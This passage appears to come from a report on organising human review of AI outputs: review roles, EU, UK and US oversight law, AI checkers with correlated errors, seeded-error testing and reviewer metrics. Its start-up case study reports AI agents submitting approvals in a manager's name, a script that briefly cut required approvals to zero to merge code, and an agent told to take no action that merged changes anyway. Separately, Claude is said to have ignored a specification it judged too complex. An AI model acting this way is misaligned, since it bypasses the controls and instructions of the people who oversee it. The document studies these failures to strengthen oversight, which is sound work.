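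The most technical objection is to caseload limits. A 2022 review of radiology found too little evidence to set limits on workload, reading speed or shift length. It noted that the double-speed reading experiment tested only five radiologists, and that people differ widely in how fast they can work accurately. Slowing people down may not reduce errors. It had no apparent effect on them in one laboratory search task, and in another study, trainee radiologists' reports late in a search were more often false alarms than real findings. Limits can also delay patients' results.

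The review rightly says that no single workload limit would suit every reviewer, but it also concludes that accuracy almost certainly falls at some point as workloads, speed and shift lengths increase. If an employer sets no limit, the workload depends on how many drafts happen to arrive. An employer can start with a provisional time allowance and adjust it after testing different checking times with seeded errors.

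## Who checks, who signs off and who can stop the work

Time set aside for review is of little use if a reviewer who finds an error can't act on it. An organisation also has to decide who sees the evidence behind an output, who can hold the output back and who answers for an error that gets through. If it splits these roles between different people, a reviewer may be blamed for something they had no power to change.

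The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation, even if the operator had little control over what happened. One of her examples is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes.

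Elish reasons from a few accidents, which can't show how often this happens. Naming a responsible reviewer also gives that person a reason to check the figures and gives people harmed by an error someone to hold to account. Her argument is therefore a strong objection to asking for a signature from someone who couldn't have found the error or couldn't have stopped the output, but not to sign-off in general.

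### Four ways to organise review

Most reviews follow one of four arrangements or combine several. The table shows how each usually works, though details vary between organisations.

| Reviewer | Evidence | Authority | Blame for an escaped error | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person who used the AI | Knows the request and usually has the sources | Can change or discard the draft | Falls on that person | Wants to finish, and nobody else looks |
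| A colleague | Has whatever the user passes on | Can usually withhold approval | Falls on both | Each relies on the other |
| A specialist team | Knows the subject or the risk, but less about the case | Depends on its standing | Falls on the team and the department it advises | Long queues, or advice that others ignore |
| An independent audit group | Sees a sample of outputs and reviews afterwards | Can report, but rarely stops a single output | Falls mostly on the people it audits | Finds the error after someone has used the output |

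The person who asked for an output can check it against what they wanted, which a colleague may not know. MacIver (2026), a programmer whose team builds a software-testing library with Anthropic's Claude, once gave Claude a detailed specification for how programs should exchange messages. Claude treated the specification as too complicated and sent every message through a channel meant for control signals. Whoever wrote the specification could see that the code didn't follow it, but a colleague who saw only the code might have taken it for the intended design. In MacIver's team, the person submitting AI-written code reviews all of it before a second person does.

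By Elish's test, someone who checks their own AI output has real control if they can discard the draft and do the job by hand. An analyst who can deliver the required ten briefings a day only by accepting most drafts unread doesn't have that choice, even though their name is on every page.

A colleague has less reason than the user to want the draft finished, but also starts with less information. Each may only skim the draft, relying on the other to check it properly. If an error gets through, the colleague will appear to have vouched for the whole page. A more precise sign-off, such as "figures compared with the filings, commentary not checked", would limit the colleague's responsibility to the part they could judge. The manager would also know that nobody had checked the commentary.

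An organisation that uses a specialist team first has to decide which specialism it needs. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, in an opinion piece for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argue that the choice should depend on the purpose of the review, with someone who knows the subject checking accuracy and someone who knows the rules checking compliance. They also ask whether the reviewer can override the tool or can only observe and report a failure. On Elish's account, specialists who can only report are badly exposed to blame, because a file may show that they examined an output but not that the department ignored their objection.

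Auditors rarely sign off individual outputs, so they are seldom blamed for errors in them, but their findings can shift blame onto reviewers. If auditors count the errors each reviewer missed but leave out how many minutes the reviewer had per draft and which objections a manager overruled, the reviewers will look careless even when the workload or the manager caused the errors. Auditors who record those facts can show when the fault lies in how the organisation arranged the work.

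### When a second reviewer helps

If two reviewers each miss 25% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 6.25% of errors (0.25 × 0.25). Two people who start from the same AI draft are unlikely to be that independent, because some errors mislead almost everyone who reads the draft, such as a misused year-to-date figure that does appear in the filing.

Let *h* be the share of errors that mislead both reviewers, and suppose that each independently misses a share *r* of the rest. Then

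share missed by one reviewer = *h* + (1 − *h*) × *r*

share missed by both = *h* + (1 − *h*) × *r*².

The table keeps each reviewer's own miss rate at 25% and changes only the overlap. The last column shows how long a second review could take, if every draft had one, before the reviews used more time than they saved. It uses the main example from the section on checking time, in which 10% of drafts are faulty and catching an error saves 590 minutes.

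| Errors that mislead both | Missed by one reviewer | Missed by both | Longest worthwhile second review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 6.25% | 11.1 minutes |
| 10% | 25% | 12.5% | 7.4 minutes |
| 20% | 25% | 20.3% | 2.8 minutes |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | None |

Giving the first reviewer more time might work as well as adding a second reviewer. Under the search formula, a reviewer who misses 25% of errors in seven minutes would miss about 6% in fourteen. A second reviewer helps more than extra time only if the two notice different things, perhaps because one knows accounting and the other knows how the AI tends to fail.

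The organisation can reduce the overlap by having the second reviewer work before seeing the AI's answer, as Pesapane advises for scans. For the briefing, a second analyst could take all nine figures from the filings without opening the draft, then compare them with the draft's. At three minutes a figure, this takes 27 minutes, which is more than any second review in the table would save. Even if the two reviewers' misses were completely unrelated, it would save time overall only if an escaped error caused more than about 24 hours of rework. An error in a board paper may cause that much, but one in a routine briefing probably wouldn't.

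### Settling disagreements and stopping the work

The rule for settling disagreements between two reviewers affects how many faulty outputs are approved. Suppose each reviewer misses 25% of faulty outputs and rejects 5% of correct ones, independently of the other.

| Rule | Faulty outputs that pass | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Either reviewer can reject | 6.25% | 9.75% |
| Both must agree to reject | 43.75% | 0.25% |
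| A third reviewer decides when they disagree | 15.6% | 0.7% |

If both reviewers must agree to hold an output, more errors get through than the 25% that one reviewer alone would miss. The third row assumes that the third reviewer starts afresh and is no better than the other two. In practice, the third reviewer can read the objection. If it gives the line of the filing and the number printed there, settling it may take a minute, and the third reviewer should make far fewer mistakes than the table implies. A good rule for most offices would therefore let either reviewer hold an output until a third person has looked at the specific objection.

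A manager may still need to overrule a reviewer, for example when a deadline matters more than a doubtful figure. The manager should then sign the decision and take responsibility for it. Reviewers also need to feel safe objecting. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, advised that reviewers need the authority to override AI output and confidence that they won't be penalised for it, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The ICO also wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the system and couldn't show that they had really assessed its output.

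Rejecting one draft does little if the AI keeps making the same mistake. Three analysts might each correct a year-to-date figure without knowing about the others, while a fourth misses the error. Someone has to see all the corrections and rejected drafts, and have the power to stop staff using the tool for that task. The law firm DLA Piper recommends recording and analysing overrides, and using patterns of disagreement to improve monitoring, training and the system itself.

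For AI it classes as high-risk, EU law also distinguishes between rejecting an output and stopping the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system's design must allow the people overseeing it to disregard or reverse an output, and to halt the system safely with a "stop" button or similar. Under the Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers, the organisations that use such systems, must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities if they have reason to think that the system, even when used as instructed, may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

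A team's power to stop using an AI tool depends on having another way to do the work. If staff can still write briefings by hand, they can switch the tool off for a week. A team that has lost the skill or the staff to do this may keep using a tool it knows to be faulty.

### Approvals at a fintech start-up

Even a strict approval rule can leave it unclear whether a person made the decision. Bashi AI, a London start-up that builds credit-analysis software for lenders, was preparing for an outside audit of how it protects clients' confidential documents. It chose to show auditors that code entered the main version of its product only after passing a required automatic test and getting approval from someone other than its author. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined 786 changes that the company merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. AI agents contributed to about 84% of them.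 Manji was the company's technical lead and directed many of the agents.

From 3 October, the rule applied without exception to the main version. Excluding routine updates by a bot, all 263 changes merged into it by the cutoff had a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that an AI agent had submitted through Manji's account. Of those 71 changes, 57 also had signs that an agent had helped to write them, although GitHub showed one person approving another's code.

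GitHub's record of an approval contains the account, the version of the code and the time. The agents had no accounts of their own, so one agent would review a colleague's change, confirm that the tests had passed and submit the approval from Manji's account. Manji had made some of these decisions and left others to the agent, but nobody recorded which. As a result, nobody can now tell whether a person read the changes that received the 71 approvals.

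Engineers' accounts approved the other 192 changes, but approval didn't always mean a person had read the code closely. One of the two engineers used AI agents to read changes, run tests and draft reviews, then checked the agents' findings and decided whether to approve. This engineer usually read much of each change but not every line. Manji points out that a person who checks an agent's findings may share its blind spots. In the formula for two reviewers, *h* may be large, because the person looks mainly where the agent has already looked.

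Conditions on approvals also got lost. On 16 October, the same engineer approved two agent-built changes on the condition that a figure was fixed, because it would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged both changes without the fix. The engineer had reported the problem, but an auditor counting approvals would see only the engineer's name on a change with a known fault. This is very close to what Elish describes. Manji recommends putting any condition in a formal request for changes, which doesn't count as an approval. An office can do the same by not accepting "approved, subject to" as a sign-off.

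GitHub also cancelled approvals on protected versions of the product if someone changed the code afterwards. This happened to 84 of 332 changes after the company began working under the rule, and 83 of them received a new approval before merging. A team that approves documents by email has no such protection. An analyst might approve a briefing at eleven and a colleague might change a figure at half past, and the briefing would still carry the analyst's approval even though the analyst never saw the new figure.

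The agents could also suspend the rule, because Manji's account could change the settings. On 29 September, a script reduced the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the requirement ten seconds later. Manji found no suspensions from 3 October onwards, but the agents kept using the same account. Written instructions were weak protection. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two changes anyway. By early October, the company had written 45 standing corrections for its agents, and 35 of them existed only as text.

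Manji proposes giving agents separate accounts, counting only approvals from listed people, and letting only people change the settings. The company had not yet tested these measures. The case covers three engineers at one start-up, and Manji managed the two who answered questions about their reviews. Still, the basic weakness can occur wherever software can approve something in a person's name, such as an invoice or insurance claim.

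Both engineers said that review mattered most when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or boundary values. One found a test that passed in the automatic check but failed in three of five runs on the engineer's own computer. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about coding agents, similarly argues that reading every line has never been the most effective way to validate a change. These accounts give a reason to record what the reviewer tested as well as whether they approved the change.

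### Who reviews AI-written code at Anthropic

Anthropic's accounts of its own practice describe a similar division of work between people and AI. Its *Running an AI-native engineering org* reports that writing code now rarely slows down the team that makes Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and that the bottlenecks are now verification, code review and security. Manji, citing the company's posts, reports that AI agents comment on nearly every proposed change but don't approve any, and that engineers review the intent of a change instead of every line.

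Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a one-line change to a working service that looked routine but would have broken the service's authentication. An AI reviewer flagged the change as critical, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught the problem. Anthropic also puts its secure-coding rules into files that its agents read, and updates the relevant file when an agent discovers a new class of bug.

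The company sells both the coding agent and the AI reviewer, and one success isn't enough to show how many errors the reviewer misses. The division of labour also changes what a human approval means. An engineer who reviews only the intent of a change can't reasonably answer for a faulty line that nobody expected them to read. The organisation should state this limit in advance, or the engineer may be blamed for an error the AI reviewer missed.

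Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* calls for customers who set up AI review to turn on a setting that requires approval from a *code owner*, someone responsible for that part of the code. This is close to Manji's proposal, but it works only if agents can't use the code owner's account. According to Manji, GitHub's AI reviewer can now submit approvals as well as comments, and its approvals count towards the number a project requires.

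### Legal duties in the European Union

Three articles of the EU's AI Act deal with the people who oversee AI. Article 4, on AI literacy, covers organisations that provide or use AI systems, whether or not the systems are high-risk. It has applied since February 2025, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has weakened it. The amending law has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). Organisations previously had to do their best to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but under the final text from the Council of the EU (2026) they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. An employer could probably meet this duty with a course that doesn't make anyone better at checking AI outputs.

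Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that the Omnibus postponed their human oversight requirements but did not change them. The requirements will apply to listed uses in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. They will apply to AI in products already covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. A briefing on three companies' accounts would not normally fall into either group.

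Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Vicente and Matute's experiments with warnings suggest that awareness alone may not achieve much.

When a system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces, the article also requires at least two competent people to verify the match separately before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Because the reviewers start from the same AI match, they may still miss many of the same errors.

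Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system (the deployer) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". The article doesn't mention time for oversight or limit the number of cases, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. A lawyer could argue that support includes enough time to do the job. Time could also become a duty if the provider's instructions, which deployers must follow, set a maximum caseload.

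A guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, recommends an oversight structure that includes managers, technical staff, lawyers and auditors. The guide, which isn't legally binding, also recommends training that ends with an assessment and a mode that inserts errors on purpose to test whether users trust the system too much.

### How the UK and US rules differ

Under UK data protection law, if a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on somebody, such as refusing them credit, and no person took a meaningful part in it, the organisation must provide safeguards, including a way to contest the decision. According to *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026), the current rules took effect on 5 February 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets out the regulator's test for meaningful involvement. US bank supervisors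 instead use *effective challenge*, which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines as critical analysis by objective experts who can bring about changes.

| | UK draft guidance | US bank guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What people review | Each significant decision about a person | Statistical and other quantitative models |
| When they review it | Before the decision takes effect | Usually before first use, then through monitoring |
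| What reviewers need | Training, the relevant data, and discretion and authority to alter the decision | Expertise, independence, and the standing and influence to bring about change |
| Role of sampling | Ad hoc spot checks are not enough | Internal audit judges whether the controls work |
| Status in late 2026 | Draft | Final, but not enforceable in itself |

Under the UK test, an organisation can't rely on audits alone, because decisions outside the sample would have no human involvement. An approval that an agent submitted in a manager's name wouldn't be enough either, unless a person had considered the case. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the person took part, information that Bashi AI's approvals lack. The draft sets no minimum time, but a reviewer who spends five seconds on a loan application can hardly have taken the relevant data into account.

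Organisations may still be unsure what to do. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that they implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO will keep its previous guidance in place until it finalises the new version, which will also inform a statutory code of practice (*Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). Its guidance on AI and automated decisions was still forthcoming on 13 November 2026 (*AdTech 3.0*, 2026).

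The US definition of effective challenge comes closest to answering Elish, because it requires reviewers to have influence as well as expertise, so a specialist team that merely lent its name to decisions would not meet it. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued the guidance containing this definition in April 2026, replacing a 2011 version, and expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it doesn't cover the drafts that many bank staff now have to check, and banks must choose their own controls for those. The agencies plan to request information on both kinds of AI, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

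## Tools for checking outputs and for testing the reviewers

An analyst with the authority to reject a briefing still has to find the wrong figure in it. Software can help reviewers find errors faster, and organisations can also use it to test how often reviewers catch them. However, some tools speed up review mainly by leading reviewers to check less.

### Tools that make one check easier

Linking each figure to its line in the filing helps reviewers find errors faster, and Lijo expects automatic tests and displays of what changed between versions to do the same.

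A link shows the part of the source the AI used, which may be the wrong column. If the draft leaves out a restatement, no link will lead the reviewer to it.

A display of the differences between versions helps when an AI revises a document that a person has already approved. The reviewer reads only the changed lines, but a change can make an unchanged line wrong. For example, if the AI corrects one company's revenue, the display highlights the new number but not a later sentence that still calls the company the largest of the three.

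An automatic test can recalculate every margin from the filings in seconds, and its accuracy doesn't drop over a long day. But it finds only the kinds of error its author thought of. If the same AI wrote the draft and the test, both may take figures from the same wrong column.

### Showing the evidence or explaining the answer

In an experiment with 162 members of the US public, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of help for checking AI answers. Participants judged answers about details in three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages that best matched the answer, and a third read an AI-written explanation.

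| Help | Seconds per correct decision | Workload (0 to 20) | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 11.6 | 74% | 91% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 9.7 | 81% | 84% |
| AI-written explanation | 25.4 | 9.5 | 41% | 98% |

The last two columns are approximations based on the study's overall accuracy and acceptance rates. People with the passages worked faster than those with the full article and caught about as many wrong answers. People with the AI explanation were fastest but missed more than half of the wrong answers. Their overall accuracy was still 81% because they accepted nearly all the right answers. People with the full article scored 86%, a difference that could be due to chance.

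For every hundred answers, reviewers who used the AI explanation instead of the full article saved about 34 minutes but missed ten more errors. The explanation was therefore worth using only if a missed error caused less than about 3.4 minutes of rework. If 10% of answers were wrong instead of 30%, the limit would be about ten minutes.

The result doesn't show that every AI explanation is harmful. Irons and colleagues had instructed the AI to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes objected anyway. Participants had read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so they had reason to take a justification as a sign that the answer was correct. An AI that gives arguments for and against an answer might mislead people less.

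The three groups were about equally accurate on short facts, such as a location, but on lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than those with the explanation. Reviewers may therefore need only links to check a briefing's figures, but they should have the whole filing to check its conclusions.

Heatmaps reduced automation bias in a mammography study led by Filippo Pesapane, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 examinations without AI, then with an AI's suggested grade, and finally with the grade and a heatmap of the areas the AI had focused on. The researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's grades by one category without telling the radiologists.

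When readers saw the AI's grade first, they followed the altered grade in 36.1% of cases without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. The rate among the least experienced readers fell from 41.7% to 20.0%. With heatmaps, the most experienced readers still followed about one altered grade in six.

Forming a view before seeing the AI's grade, as Pesapane recommends, did little by itself to protect readers from its errors. Readers who graded first still changed a correct grade to match the AI's altered one in 33.9% of cases, or 17.2% with heatmaps.

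The heatmaps may have helped less than these figures suggest. Readers used them last, after seeing the same images twice, though at least a month separated the sessions. The researchers also created the AI's errors by altering its grades. If the heatmaps still reflected the AI's original analysis, some would have conflicted with the altered grades and so revealed the errors. When an AI makes a mistake of its own, the heatmap may match the mistake.

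Both studies are consistent with the view that tools for gathering information carry less risk than tools that recommend a decision. Irons and colleagues take this view from older research on automation. Reviewers can inspect a passage or heatmap for themselves, but a written justification gives them a reason to stop checking. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's predictions made people more confident but no more accurate.

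### When a confidence rating is wrong

Reviewers can use a confidence rating to decide which outputs deserve more attention. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial from June 2026, tested such a rating with 72 physicians who diagnosed six written cases. All could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical confidence rating with a traffic light.

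The rating was three AI models' average confidence in the recommendation. Under the trial's registered plan, the light was red if this average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green only if it was 100%, and orange in between. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial can't show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light helped, because the same physicians saw both. It also tested the rating on errors that the researchers had inserted. GPT-5.1, one of the three rating models, had also written the advice. It may be good at spotting errors that someone else inserted but give high ratings to its own mistakes.

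A wrong green light can make a reviewer miss an error they would otherwise have caught. If *f* is the share of faulty outputs that the rating flags, then

catch rate = *f* × (catch rate when flagged) + (1 − *f*) × (catch rate when not flagged).

Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors without a rating, 95% when the rating flags the draft and 40% when it doesn't. If the rating flags 90% of faulty drafts, the reviewer catches about 90% of errors. If it flags 60%, the reviewer catches 73%, fewer than without a rating. With these invented figures, the rating helps only if it flags more than about 73% of faulty drafts. The assumed drop to 40% is plausible, since the detection rate of mammogram readers in the eye-tracking study fell about as low on cancers that the AI tool had missed.

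*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that confidence ratings can also affect how sure people are of themselves, as their own confidence moved towards the confidence the AI displayed. This increased overconfidence among people who were already overconfident but less confident than the AI. Even a display of uncertainty can increase reliance on the AI. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), one such display raised reported reliance from 68% to 74%.

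Before showing reviewers a rating, an organisation should test it on real errors from its own work. The most important figure is the share of faulty drafts that would have received a green light.

### Why an AI checker may share the first AI's mistakes

A second AI can check every draft before a person sees it, but it may accept the same errors as the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

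share accepted by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, they both accept the same 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured in models' answers, that share rises to 8%.

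In a test of 15 models with openly available weights, pairs of models both accepted an average of 13.3% of false claims. Up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. Half the claims in the test were false, so this share would be much lower in ordinary drafts, where fewer claims are false.

Choosing a checker from a different family of models may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues found that a checker's own accuracy mattered more than its family. When they read the models' judgements from internal activity, pairs from different families had less correlated errors than same-family pairs (0.26 compared with 0.36), but still jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another method of reading the activity, pairs from different families did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

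Better models may also make mistakes that are more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

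Adding more AI checkers helps less than their number suggests. If the correlation between each pair is *r*, then *k* checkers are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.39, so nine AI judges were worth only about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. With the same correlation, the three models behind the physicians' traffic light would be worth about 1.7.

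Some newer results are more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the errors that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made when checking other AI systems' work. On average, the models' errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks, so they could correct many of each other's mistakes. But even a low overlap can be higher than chance. Two models that each erred on a random 15% of items would both be wrong on only about 8% of the items that either got wrong.

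AI checkers are more useful if they have to produce evidence. A checker could quote the line of the filing behind each figure, with its column heading, so that the analyst can confirm it in seconds. Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to test a checker by asking it separately about a claim and its opposite. If it accepts both "revenue rose" and "revenue fell" for the same period, it must be wrong about one of them. The test can't detect an error when the checker accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

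### Choosing what to review

A team without time to check every output thoroughly can check them all quickly, check only the riskiest or check a random sample. Suppose a team receives 150 briefings a week, of which 15 are faulty, and has time for 50 full checks. A full check catches 80% of errors, and a check a third as long catches about 42%, according to the search formula. Ten of the faulty briefings are among the 50 with the highest risk scores.

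| Use of the same hours | Faulty briefings checked | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full checks of 50 random briefings | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| Quick checks of all 150 | 15 | 6.2 | 8.8 |
| Full checks of the riskiest 50 | 10 | 8 | 7 |

The team could fully check all 150 briefings if it had three times the hours, and would miss only three of the 15 faulty ones. With the hours it has, it catches the most faulty briefings by fully checking the 50 with the highest risk scores, provided those 50 include at least eight of the faulty ones. If they include fewer, quick checks of all 150 catch more.

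A good risk score includes both the likelihood of an error and the harm it would do. A board paper with a 3% chance of an error that causes 100 hours of rework has an expected loss of three hours, while rough notes with a 20% chance of needing a half-hour correction have an expected loss of six minutes.

The AI's own confidence may be a poor basis for a score. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sending an AI's less confident answers to people would improve results. The AI alone was right on 68.9% of questions, and the combination on 69.3%. The gain was small because the AI's confidence was distributed similarly across its right and wrong answers, and because the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions. The participants were members of the public, and specialists might have corrected more errors.

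Even with a good risk score, reviewers need to check some outputs at random. If they check only the 50 riskiest of 150 briefings, every error they find will be in that group, and the score will look perfect. If five of the other 100 briefings are faulty, nobody will notice. If an update to the AI raised that number to 15, the team's records would look the same as before.

Suppose the team also checks ten of the 100 low-risk briefings at random each week, which takes under six hours. If these checks reveal every error, the team should find about two faulty briefings among the 40 it checks over four weeks, which suggests about 20 among all 400 low-risk briefings from those weeks. After the update, the team would find about six instead of two. The sample has to be random because people who pick "a few typical ones" tend to choose short or easy-to-check drafts.

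### How many clean audits are enough

A team that wants to stop reviewing some type of output has to show that the AI rarely gets it wrong. A run of clean audits is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random outputs are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that *n* clean audits leave plausible at 95% confidence, which is approximately

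3/*n*.

By the *rule of three*, a manager who audits 30 drafts and finds no errors can rule out an error rate above about 10%, but not one of 8%. In the main example on checking time, review stopped being worthwhile below an error rate of 0.85%. According to Lijo, showing that the rate is no higher than that takes 352 audits with no errors. At 34 minutes each, those audits would take about 200 hours. If the auditors found one error, they would need about 560 audits in total to show the same thing.

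The rule works only if the auditors miss nothing. If they catch only 80% of errors, 352 clean audits support a limit of about 1.1% instead of 0.85%. The limit also applies only to the kind of work and the version of the AI that were sampled. Clean audits of briefings on American companies are weak evidence about briefings on Japanese ones, and the count should start again after a major update.

### Seeded errors and the airport model

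When real errors are rare, audits take a long time to show how well reviewers catch them. Seeded errors, which the organisation plants itself, give results sooner because it knows where they are. Airports have used this idea for decades. In *threat image projection*, software inserts stored images of weapons or bombs into the X-rays of usually 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. If a screener presses the alarm button, the software immediately shows whether the threat was artificial. A message also appears if the screener misses the image (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

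In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport. Screeners' scores predicted how well they did in almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. Seeded errors can therefore measure a skill that matters on the job.

However, scoring one person reliably takes many test images. With about 100 images per screener, 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people, and the rest was chance. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 80%, and ideally more than 90%, when a score has consequences for someone. Reaching 90% would take about 390 images per screener, by their formula.

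Few offices could test each reviewer 100 times. A team of ten that put errors into 3% of its 150 weekly briefings would test each person about once a fortnight, so 100 tests each would take more than four years. Such a team can use seeded errors to measure its overall catch rate, but not to rank its members.

#### Estimating how many real errors escaped

Suppose a team places 40 errors among 1,000 letters about insurance claims. Reviewers catch 30 of them and also find 12 real errors. Their catch rate on seeded errors is 30/40, or 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 86%. If they catch real errors at the same rate, then

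real errors present = real errors found / catch rate = 12/0.75 = 16.

Reviewers missed about four real errors. The interval for the catch rate puts the number between two and eight, and chance variation in the 12 real errors widens that range.

The estimate assumes that seeded and real errors are equally hard to find. If reviewers caught 75% of seeded errors but only 50% of real ones, the letters contained 24 real errors and the reviewers missed 12, three times the estimate.

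Airport research shows how this assumption can fail. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that about one projected threat in six lined up unnaturally with the other items in the bag, which made it easier to spot. They estimate that without this flaw, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. The difference is small, but a careless office test could be much less accurate, for example if every seeded figure were a round number. The best source of seeded errors is a list of real ones that escaped earlier reviews, including omissions.

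Seeding can also change the catch rate it measures. The 40 seeded errors in the example raise the share of faulty letters from about 1.6% to 5.6%, and people miss fewer errors when errors are more common. The 75% catch rate may therefore apply only while seeding continues.

#### Keeping seeded errors out of finished work

A team that puts false figures into real documents could end up sending one to a client. At airports, the screener has to examine the bag again without the artificial threat. An office can follow the same approach with a few safeguards:

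- The team seeds a copy, and keeps the original draft unchanged.
- Someone other than the reviewer keeps a list of every seeded error.
- The software blocks the seeded copy from release, even if the reviewer approves it.
- The reviewer learns the result at once and then reviews the original.
- The team doesn't seed urgent work, such as a scan for a patient in an emergency department.

The second review matters because a reviewer who finds the seeded error may stop looking and miss a real one. Reviewers should know, as the screeners in Buser's study did, that the organisation seeds errors, but they should not know when or where.

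### Measures of reviewers that mislead

Managers often judge reviewers by numbers the software already collects. These numbers all depend on something besides the quality of the review, and reviewers can improve each one without checking any better.

| Measure | Why it misleads | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | It depends on how many outputs are faulty | Approve about as many as the manager expects |
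| Time per item | Hard drafts take longer, and an open draft may have no reader | Skim, or leave the draft open |
| Comments | Good drafts need few | Add trivial remarks |
| Overrides | They include false alarms | Change correct wording |

The experiment by Irons and colleagues shows how the first two can fail. Since 70% of the answers were right, a manager might want a 70% approval rate. People with the full article came closest, at 71.5%, but missed about a quarter of the wrong answers. People with the passages approved only 64.7% and caught at least as many errors. Someone who approved a random 70% of answers without reading them would have matched the target and caught only 30% of the errors.

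The fastest group missed the most errors, but the slowest group did no better than the middle group. A manager who rewarded speed would have chosen the AI-written explanations. Asking reviewers how confident they were would not have revealed the problem either, because all three groups averaged between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5.

A reviewer's override rate does not show how well they find errors, even if overrides look like evidence of real checking. Suppose two reviewers each receive 100 drafts, ten of them faulty, and each overrides ten. One catches nine errors and raises one false alarm, while the other catches two errors and raises eight false alarms. Their override rates are identical, so a rule that flags reviewers who rarely override would miss the weaker one.

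Managers get a better measure if they look at both the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch and the false alarms in a random sample of outputs that reviewers rejected or altered. Reviewers can game these measures too, by warning each other about a seeded draft or learning to recognise its style, and they will be more tempted to do so if their pay depends on the score. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their results, but an office that runs far fewer tests per person would do better to use the results for training.

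### What a record must hold for a later audit

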